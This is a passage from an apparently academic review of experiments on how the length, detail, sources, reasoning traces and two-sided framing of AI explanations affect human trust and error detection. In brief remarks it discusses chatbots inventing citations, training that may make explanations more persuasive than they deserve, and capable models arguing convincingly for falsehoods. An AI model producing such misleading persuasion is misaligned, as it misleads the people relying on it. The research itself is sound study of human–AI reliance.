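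Everyone reviewed the same plans, so the amount of detail can't explain these differences. The group with the most to do also didn't perform best. One possible reason is that identifying an assumption leads readers more directly to a mistake. Suppose a plan for summarizing customer reviews begins by discarding every review under ten words. A reader who has to name the assumption may realize that the AI treated short reviews as worthless, and object that a three-word review like "crashes every time" is useful. A reader who has to imagine the step failing may think only about how much longer the summary would be.

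### The price of relying

Supporters of the cost–benefit argument can explain cognitive forcing without assuming that people switch from intuitive to deliberate thinking. In their view, forcing changes how much effort people save by relying on the AI. If people have to click a button to see a suggestion, relying on it takes slightly more work than before. If they have to decide first, they can't save the effort of deciding, and keeping their own answer takes no more work. If the AI's answer then differs from theirs, they learn without extra effort that one of the two must be wrong.

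In the earlier example, people relied on the AI when a laborious text made checking take 5 units of effort for a gain of only 1.8. Suppose the interface makes everyone work on the problem first, which takes 4 units, and that this work counts toward the check. Finishing the check then takes only 1 more unit, which is less than the gain of 1.8, so people finish it.

If people spend the 4 units on something useless, such as copying out the AI's answer by hand, checking still takes 5 units and they still rely on the AI. On this account, forcing effort should work only to the extent that the effort is part of checking. That fits the advantage of the question about assumptions, although Ghosh and colleagues did not design their experiment to test this account.

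In the same example, people have a reason to dislike forcing. Someone who simply relies on the 80% accurate AI expects a reward of 8. Someone who is forced to do the work expects 9.8 but spends 5 units of effort, which leaves 4.8. Forcing makes the final answers more accurate but leaves the person worse off. It makes sense when mistakes harm somebody else, as with the clerk and the applicant, but a person working only for their own benefit would switch it off. As a compromise, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the few decisions where it is likely to improve the result.

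Hiding the photograph during the 30-second wait could help test this account. The wait should still help if an interruption is enough to make people deliberate, but not if they have to use the time to start solving the problem. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own guess while they waited, which is consistent with both accounts.

Making people think harder also helps only if the information they have can reveal the AI's mistake. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people low in Need for Cognition. A patient's file may not contain enough information to settle the question, however long someone thinks about it. In the meal experiment, by contrast, a participant who looked again could see the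 rice that the AI had missed.

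## Experiments on how much an explanation says

The cognitive forcing experiments mostly changed what people had to do with an explanation. Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed how detailed the explanation is. Some tested how well people understood the system or how long they took, and others recorded how confident people felt, whether they accepted the AI's answer or whether they noticed its mistakes. More detail can improve one of these outcomes and leave another unchanged or worse.

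### Complete and truthful explanations

Before language models could write explanations, researchers mostly varied how fully a system described its own workings. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) played 17 people up to eight songs that a recommendation program had chosen for them. The program found listeners with similar tastes, picked other artists those listeners liked, then used features such as loudness and tempo to choose songs. Participants received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it.

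The researchers varied how complete and how "sound" the explanations were. A more complete explanation covered more of the system, and a sounder one described it more accurately. The most complete versions included a flow chart of the whole process and showed all 15 similar listeners, while the least complete had no flow chart and showed only five. The soundest versions showed some of the 100 decision trees that the program used to choose songs. The least sound version replaced them with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness.

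The researchers measured understanding by subtracting the number of each person's incorrect statements about the program from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Completeness | Soundness | Understanding | Trust and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Best, with three of the top four scores | Most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly near the bottom | Little perceived benefit for the effort |
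| Low | High | Among the worst | Little perceived benefit for the effort |
| High | Low | Second-best average | Most perceived benefit for the effort, but least trust |

Most people given the medium version understood the program poorly, though Kulesza and colleagues had expected that version to strike the best balance and the fullest version to overwhelm people. The one-feature rule was easy to read, but people had trouble believing it. One participant couldn't see why loudness was the only feature that kept coming up.

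The results favor detail, but only four or five people read each version. A researcher also sat with them and asked for a reason after every song, which made them use the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina similarly made people use the explanation by withholding the AI's answer. The study shows what people can learn from a full explanation when someone makes them work with it, but it can't show whether they would catch more mistakes, because a song recommendation has no right answer.

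Even in this setting, one detailed sheet could draw attention away from another. People with the complicated decision trees looked at the flow chart about half as often as people with the one-feature rule (0.8 times versus 1.4), although of all the sheets, the flow chart helped people most in describing the process. Every participant also assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, even though one of the sheets listed all the features the program used.

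### More lines and more concepts

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured more precisely how much effort it takes to use an explanation. They recruited 100 people for each of six online experiments. The tasks involved choosing food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from experience. The explanation was a list of rules, such as that the alien is sad on rainy weekends and that a sad alien wants spices. Participants saw the day's conditions, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

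Some experiments varied the number of rules, from two lines to ten. Others varied the number of new concepts, such as "sad", that people had to work out to reach the answer. In tasks about food, each extra line added about 3.8 seconds and each extra concept about 8.4 seconds. In tasks about medicine, a line added about 3.3 seconds and a concept about 4.6. It makes sense that concepts would add more cognitive load than lines, because a reader can skip a rule that doesn't apply, but these readers needed every new concept and had to connect it to the others.

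People were faster when an explanation defined a concept inside the rule that used it than when it named the concept and defined it on its own line. The difference was about 15 seconds when the subject was food and 12 seconds when it was medicine, although the researchers had expected separate definitions to save time. People also gave higher ratings to the explanations that kept the definition inside the rule. A chatbot that introduces a technical term to keep its sentences short may therefore make more work for its readers.

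The researchers' figures suggest that the amount of detail affected accuracy more than they concluded. They concluded that it had little effect, and they report weights of −0.012 per line for food and −0.017 for medicine, which they describe as logistic weights. Logistic weights that small would make the effect of eight extra lines tiny, and with about 1,000 answers in each experiment, they would be indistinguishable from chance. Yet the researchers report strong statistical evidence for them. The numbers fit much better as changes in probability, which would mean that going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points with food and 14 with medicine.

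Extra concepts tended to have the opposite effect. People took longer but seemed to make slightly fewer mistakes, though the evidence was clear only for medicine. The researchers suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully, as supporters of detailed explanations hope.

These participants had good reason to be careful, since the researchers told them to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. They also had to take the rules as true, so they could check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, but not whether the AI had the wrong rule.

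### Showing how a model calculates

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could catch a model's mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some learned that the model used two of the facts, and others that it used all eight. Half of those with a model also saw how it calculated the price, which in the two-fact version included $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

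The model's main weakness is that it adds $350,000 for each bathroom no matter how many bedrooms there are, so it prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers put such an apartment at the end of the first experiment. People who could see the calculation corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction, even though they should have been in the best position to spot the problem. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

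Seeing the calculation helped people understand the model, and those who saw the two-fact version were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw none of its workings, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment they also said they had more confidence in the model, but their estimates didn't reflect this.

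The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, a form of cognitive forcing, and the researchers detected no harm from showing the calculation. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the calculation once again made smaller corrections than people who didn't. When the message appeared, participants made larger corrections on average, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups.

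Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who understood the model would have guessed a high number. But the problem remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the problem to information overload, but they never measured mental load. Participants may have had capacity left but looked at the calculation instead of the apartment. They also received a flat payment, so they had no financial reason to look harder.

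The red message can be produced without first finding the AI's mistake, unlike the blue path in the maze experiment, because a program can recognize an unusual apartment without knowing what it is worth. The researchers suggest training a second model to recognize such apartments. A warning of a few words could then help people notice mistakes that the full calculation led them to overlook.

### Longer texts and confidence

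Language models made it easy to produce longer or shorter explanations in ordinary sentences. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. In the experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

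Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and the rest with no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Depending on the model, the typical long explanation was 64 to 115 words and the typical short one 24 to 34. Different people saw the same question with different lengths, so the results can't be due to harder questions having longer explanations.

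People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one without reasons, and more confident still with a long one. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers say people discriminate well if they are more confident in the AI's right answers than in its wrong ones. This is separate from calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches the AI's accuracy.

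Suppose an AI answers five questions and gets three right. The table shows invented confidence ratings from one reader who sees short texts, one who sees long texts, and one who is good at spotting mistakes.

| AI answer | Short texts | Long texts | Good at spotting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 (right) | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| 3 (right) | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| 4 (wrong) | 70% | 85% | 65% |
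| 5 (wrong) | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| **Average confidence** | **60%** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Discrimination** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **1.0** |

The AI is right 60% of the time, so the reader with short texts is appropriately confident on average, while the other two are overconfident by 15 percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration more finely. They grouped answers with similar ratings, compared each group's average rating with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the gaps.

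Discrimination is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher rating. The five answers make six such pairs. The reader with short texts rates the right answer higher in three of them, a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The long texts raise every rating by 15 points, so the order and the score stay the same. The reader who is good at spotting mistakes uses the same five ratings as the reader with long texts, but gives the highest ones to the right answers.

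In the experiment, discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons, with moderate evidence of no real difference. It was about 0.6 with the models' ordinary explanations, which another group had judged. It was much higher, at about 0.75 to 0.78, for the models' internal confidence, the probability they assigned to their own answers. The internal confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

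People were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones when the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Changing how certain an explanation sounded helped people more than adding dozens of words of reasoning, but it didn't help them answer the questions. When people overruled the model on the exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

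Most participants lacked the knowledge to check what they read, so a longer explanation mainly gave them more claims to take on trust. A physicist might gain much more from the extra steps in an explanation of a physics problem. The researchers found no clear difference between people who rated themselves as more or less knowledgeable, but few participants thought they knew much about any of the topics.

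Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people judged the texts superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy. They also suggest that training could make chatbots' explanations more convincing than they should be. Companies train language models partly on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

### Longer texts and acceptance

More confidence should lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. If the readers in the example accept any answer they rate at 65% or higher, the reader with short texts accepts answers 1 and 4, and the reader with long texts accepts 1, 2, 4 and 5. Overreliance rises from 50% to 100% and underreliance falls from two-thirds to one-third, but each reader makes only two correct decisions out of five.

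People may not keep accepting more AI recommendations as the explanations get longer. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025), people chose a route with advice from an AI whose explanations were in Japanese. In the first experiment, people accepted more recommendations with an explanation than without one, but an explanation of 300 characters had no more effect than one of 100. In the second, people accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but the researchers found no differences between 100, 300 and 1,000.

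They conclude that acceptance stops rising at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. The exact point is uncertain because only explanations of 300 and 1,000 characters clearly did better than those of 50. But 1,000 characters had no detectable extra effect over 300, so a designer who wants people to accept a suggestion has little to gain from several paragraphs.

The choice of route was a matter of preference, with no correct answer, so accepting a route counts as neither overreliance nor appropriate reliance. A traveler who accepts a scenic route after reading about the view may have made a better choice or may only have been swayed by a pleasant description.

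Length also made no difference to people's trust ratings. This need not conflict with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, who instead asked how likely a particular answer was to be right. A person's trust in a navigation assistant can stay the same even if hearing a reason for a route makes them more willing to take it.

In *Less or More* (2025), people read a language model's recommendations on very small screens. They were more satisfied with the recommendations when an explanation was always visible than when there was none. Giving the explanation a compact structure had no detectable effect on how well they understood the AI.

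### Is medium length best for catching mistakes?

Friedman and colleagues measured error detection directly. They gave 24 professionals 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser critical-thinking test, which many employers use. Each question came with reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion written by GPT-5, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct, and the researchers had planted a mistake in the other seven. The table gives the researchers' model-based estimates of how often people judged a response correctly, with 95% intervals in brackets.

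| AI response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People noticed that a response was wrong about twice as often when it was medium-length as when it was short, and they also did well with medium-length right responses. This looks like the rise and fall that the cognitive-load argument predicts. With eight right responses and seven wrong ones, the estimates for short texts work out to about 50% correct judgments overall, compared with 53% for someone who accepted every response.

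But the intervals are wide and overlap, which doesn't rule out a real difference. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the odds of noticing a mistake in a medium text were about 3.6 times the odds in a short one (interval about 1.2 to 11) and about 2.7 times the odds in a long one (about 0.9 to 8). The medium texts therefore probably did better than the short ones, but the drop from medium to long, which would show that too much detail does harm, could be due to chance.

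Even the comparison with short texts depends heavily on which questions fell into each group. The researchers divided GPT-5's responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into the shortest, middle and longest thirds after it had written them, rather than asking for three set lengths. Each group had just over two wrong responses on average, so one medium-length response with an unusually obvious mistake could account for much of the advantage.

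Each question also came with only one response, whereas Steyvers and colleagues showed the same question with responses of several lengths. GPT-5 may have written more about questions that needed more reasoning, so people could have struggled with the long responses because the questions were harder. The researchers allowed for differences in question difficulty in their analysis, but with so few wrong responses per group, no analysis can reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the question.

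The range of lengths was also narrow. Half of the responses had 70 words or fewer, and the longest had 150. A long text in this experiment was about as long as the typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 in the earlier study. Many chatbot answers are longer, and reasoning traces can run to thousands of words. It would be surprising if readers became overloaded somewhere between 70 and 150 words, especially people who analyze information for a living.

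The most important limitation is that the researchers planted mistakes only in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. For example, one question asked whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies depends on the assumption that free speech wasn't always important to democracy. GPT-5 reasoned that the statement concerns only the present and correctly concluded "No". With a planted mistake, the explanation would keep that reasoning but end with "Yes".

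A reader can catch that mistake without knowing anything about logic or democracy, by following the reasoning to the end and comparing it with the last line. Close reading is therefore unusually helpful in this experiment, because it is almost the same as checking the answer. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, the fault is often in the reasoning, and the conclusion follows from it. Someone who reads that kind of text closely may find it more convincing.

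The planted mistakes could also favor medium-length responses. A very short response may contain too little reasoning to clearly contradict its conclusion, and readers of a long response may have lost track of the reasoning by the time they reach the conclusion. A medium response could avoid both problems. This is speculation, but if it is right, 70 words could be the best length in this experiment and still have no advantage for ordinary mistakes, where the reasoning itself is wrong.

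Even when the page showed the answer to each check, people accepted an estimated 46% to 75% of the wrong responses. Some clearly saw the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others may have noticed it and still called the response correct because most of it was correct. Participants gave a single verdict on the reasoning and conclusion together, so those readers can't be distinguished from people who skimmed.

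### Confidence, acceptance and error detection

The evidence is strongest for effects on confidence. When language models gave longer explanations for the same questions, people were more confident in the answers. Cutting irrelevant words from an explanation can also make people more confident.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions according to their beliefs and goals. If a user asked such a program why it picked up its own staff card on the way to get coffee, it might list six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. If the user asked why it took its own card instead of someone else's, it would give only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter answers and felt more confident that the system was correct. In some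 situations, giving a full explanation was worse than giving no explanation.

The route experiments suggest that a few sentences of explanation have most of the effect on acceptance. Whether that is good depends on how often the AI is right.

In these experiments, extra length alone did not reliably help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and showing the price calculation made them worse at correcting an obvious mistake. The advantage of medium-length responses is too uncertain for designers to use as a rule. Drawing attention to the apartment's unusual feature did help, as did getting people to look at it before they saw the model.

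Detail may also work better when people can take it in gradually. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), 32 people read about the data behind a real-estate recommendation tool and then wrote a critique of the system. They saw a summary or a detailed description, either all at once or in steps. People who got the details in steps wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental load as people who got summaries. Details shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. Participants still preferred the summaries.

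The size of that benefit is very uncertain because each version had only about eight people. Criticizing a system's data is also different from noticing that one of its answers is wrong. A better test of length would give some people short explanations and others long explanations of the same wrong answers, with mistakes throughout the reasoning, and would measure confidence, acceptance and error detection separately. A company that compared only how many suggestions its customers accepted could easily choose the more persuasive text without learning whether it helped them catch mistakes.

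## Experiments on what a written explanation contains

In the experiments on length, the longer texts mostly gave more reasons for the AI's answer. Other researchers have instead added sources, the model's reasoning or arguments against the answer. Even a short addition of this kind can reveal a mistake that several paragraphs of supporting reasons would not.

### One wrong answer, four kinds of help

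Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, and it wrongly answers yes. Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, or roughly half. The assistant could support its answer in any of these ways:

| Help shown with the answer "yes" | What the reader can check |
|---|---|
| One-sided reason: "Brazil is by far the largest country in South America, by both area and population." | That the sentence is true, which doesn't settle the question |
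| Reasoning trace: "South America has about 310 million people. Two-thirds of that is about 207 million. Brazil has 213 million, so yes." | The arithmetic, which is right, but not the figure of 310 million, which is wrong |
| Source: a link to a table of national populations | The real figures, after opening the page and adding them up |
| Two-sided explanation: "For: Brazil has far more people than any of its neighbors. Against: the continent has about 430 million people, so Brazil's 213 million are only half." | Which side addresses the two-thirds, and whether the arithmetic is right, but not the population figures |

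A careful reader could check every calculation in the trace and become more confident in the wrong answer. The two-sided explanation gives the relevant comparison and shows the reader which figure to look up. But if its second half only warned that population figures may be out of date, it would take time to read without revealing any error.

The source and the specific counterargument make the mistake easier to find, so the cost–benefit argument supports including them. They also give people something relevant to think about, so the cognitive-load argument does too. Neither argument gives much reason to add text that only elaborates the answer.

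### Sources and contradictions

The Brazil question comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of those the person finally gave the same wrong answer. People who avoided a mistake had often checked a source or noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself.

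The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of the questions incorrectly. Its explanations were single paragraphs of up to 180 words, and its sources were three links to real, relevant web pages.

| Help shown | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Questions answered correctly |
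|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points (multiplying the odds by about 1.8) and of wrong answers by about 5 percentage points. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But when people had both, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as they did with neither. Overall accuracy was low because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

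Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). They may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Even among people who opened a source, 63% kept the wrong answer. After opening a link, readers still have to find the relevant fact on the page and compare it with the answer.

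Contradictions are easier to use because the reader doesn't have to look anything up. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil explanation, Theta answered yes but gave the correct populations of 213 million and 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Most people still accepted the answer when the explanation contradicted it, although the text was short and required no special knowledge.

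### Evidence within reach

If people ignore links because opening them takes effort, putting the evidence beside the answer should help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried this with 208 people, who each judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

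Nearly all participants looked at the evidence. Only three never opened a document, and about 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. They used correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time.

Explanations made no clear difference to how often people used a wrong verdict. The rate was 39% with explanations of the verdict, 32% with explanations of the certainty and 36% with neither. But explanations did reduce how much people read. Without them, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had them, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The explanations quoted or summarized the evidence, so they may have saved people some reading without making them noticeably more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

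Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. Besides the position of the sources, it also differed from the Theta experiment in that participants could ask for more research instead of committing to an answer, and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. But participants opened documents at a high rate, which fits the cost–benefit argument, since they could read them with one click and without leaving the page.

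People can also trust an answer more because it has sources, even if they never read them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random, and trust was lower when people checked them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment with a representative US sample, links raised trust even when they were incorrect or the AI had made them up. Kim and colleagues found a benefit from real, relevant pages, so it may not extend to a chatbot that invents its references.

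### Reasoning traces and one-sided explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that they had little chance of solving themselves. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

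Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw one of the following: the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation written afterward, or a two-sided explanation. In the last column of the table, a larger gap means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Help shown | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
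|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. Their figures only partly support this. One-sided explanations did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People were equally accurate with traces and with two-sided explanations, at 60.4%.

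People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided explanations. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7.

Traces may have helped because some looked bad. People said that 43.5% of the traces did not help them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted only 36% of the answers that came with those traces, and their judgments were right 67% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right only 56% of the time. A confused trace can therefore usefully warn people that an answer may be wrong, but they may trust an answer too much when its trace is clear. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), one participant looked for errors where a trace repeated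 itself. Others struggled with abrupt jumps and self-corrections, and some had to check steps with a web search.

People don't reliably notice faulty reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more also found fewer errors. Missing steps were especially hard to notice, perhaps because readers fill in small gaps without realizing it.

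Delaying the reasoning or hiding it behind a button doesn't seem to solve this problem. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to six factual questions. The reasoning appeared immediately for some people, after a short delay for others, and only on request for the rest. The three groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only 22 or 23 people and accepted nearly all the answers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

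The researchers also put mistakes into half of the reasoning. People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. This drop doesn't necessarily show less overreliance, because an answer can be right even when the reasoning is flawed. In the researchers' example, the AI correctly answered that Miami isn't on the West Coast after reasoning that it is in California. Someone who noticed that mistake and rejected the answer made the wrong decision. A single sentence about certainty had a slightly larger effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI expressed confidence in its reasoning and 84% when it expressed doubt, although neither sentence gave them anything to check.

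One-sided reasoning can still be informative when people can check it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answering law school admission questions were right 48.5% of the time with only the AI's prediction and 72.5% with an explanation written by a language model. The explanations helped people accept more right answers and recover from more wrong ones, though they still recovered less than half the time. A logic question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. Someone who has never studied the relevant physics can't check an exam solution this way. However, Bansal and colleagues found no clear benefit on similar law school admission questions, so the result may depend on the particular explanations.

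### Does any fluent text raise confidence?

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation's content matters. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, rather than people, made 2,730 judgments about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations.

The explanations did not detectably improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the judges had to recognize forecasts based on corrupted data. They caught 30% of these without an explanation and 15% with one. The researchers suggest that the explanations made the strange data seem reasonable. In another task, the researchers swapped the explanations so that each described the forecast for a different week. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one.

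These results can't show that people respond in the same way, though it would be worrying if they did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference between humans and weaker AI models, which is a reason for caution. The electricity experiment is best treated as a source of hypotheses, and giving its swapped explanations to human readers would be a good test.

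### Arguments for and against

An earlier experiment on two-sided explanations did have human participants. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players tried to fool one another with facts from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and it judged 78% of the claims correctly.

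Each of the five groups had 16 people. The table shows how often they judged a claim correctly, depending on whether the AI's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict.

| Help shown | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

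When the AI was wrong, people given a one-sided explanation did worse than people with no help. Giving people a two-sided explanation instead raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the AI was right. Both changes were statistically significant.

With the Wikipedia passages, people were about as accurate overall as with the one-sided explanations (73% and 74%), but they made far fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 minute for the explanations. People given both took 2.7 minutes and did not do significantly better than those given the passages alone.

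People who read two-sided explanations usually chose the more convincing side, and they gave that as their reason in 42% of cases. In another 27%, both sides reached the same conclusion, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side. That failure was a useful clue for readers, but they might lose it with a more capable model that could argue well for a falsehood. GPT-3.5 sometimes did this already. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it stated that he ranked third in career wins, while the opposing text correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who didn't know the ranking could see where the two sides disagreed, but not which was right.

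The two-sided display also left out the AI's verdict, while the one-sided explanation included it. Some of the change may therefore have come from withholding the answer, as in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, rather than from the opposing argument. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports presenting opposing arguments in a longer exchange. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one system that argued for a randomly chosen side. People who already held mainstream scientific views benefited most.

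Mentioning an alternative isn't enough to help people reject wrong AI suggestions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with another option, sometimes the one a person was likely to pick. People accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with ordinary one-sided explanations. The contrastive explanations discussed two options but argued only for the AI's. When people had already made their own choice, the comparison gave reasons against it, which may have made the AI's mistake more persuasive.

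### The cost of hearing both sides

A two-sided explanation takes more reading. Palod and colleagues allowed up to 250 words for a one-sided explanation and up to 250 for each side of a two-sided one. The extra text can be of little help. In their example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes it might have made, such as forgetting to divide by two. The reader would have to redo much of the calculation to check for them.

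The results of Si and colleagues also show a cost in accuracy. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones gained 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost 14 when it was right. If *p* is the share of questions the AI gets right, and these effects stay the same as *p* changes, two-sided explanations improve overall accuracy only when:

> 21 × (1 − *p*) > 14 × *p*

Two-sided explanations raise overall accuracy when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. The AI in this experiment was right 78% of the time, and at that rate they would lower overall accuracy by about 6 points. The figures from Palod and colleagues give a similar threshold of about 64%. Their AI was right half the time, as was the single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment, so both studies tested two-sided explanations at a level of AI accuracy where they had the best chance of helping.

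The threshold rises if being misled by a wrong AI answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does five times as much harm, two-sided explanations are worthwhile until the AI is right about 88% of the time. For a more accurate AI, it may be better to show the opposing case only when its confidence is low or the decision is especially serious.

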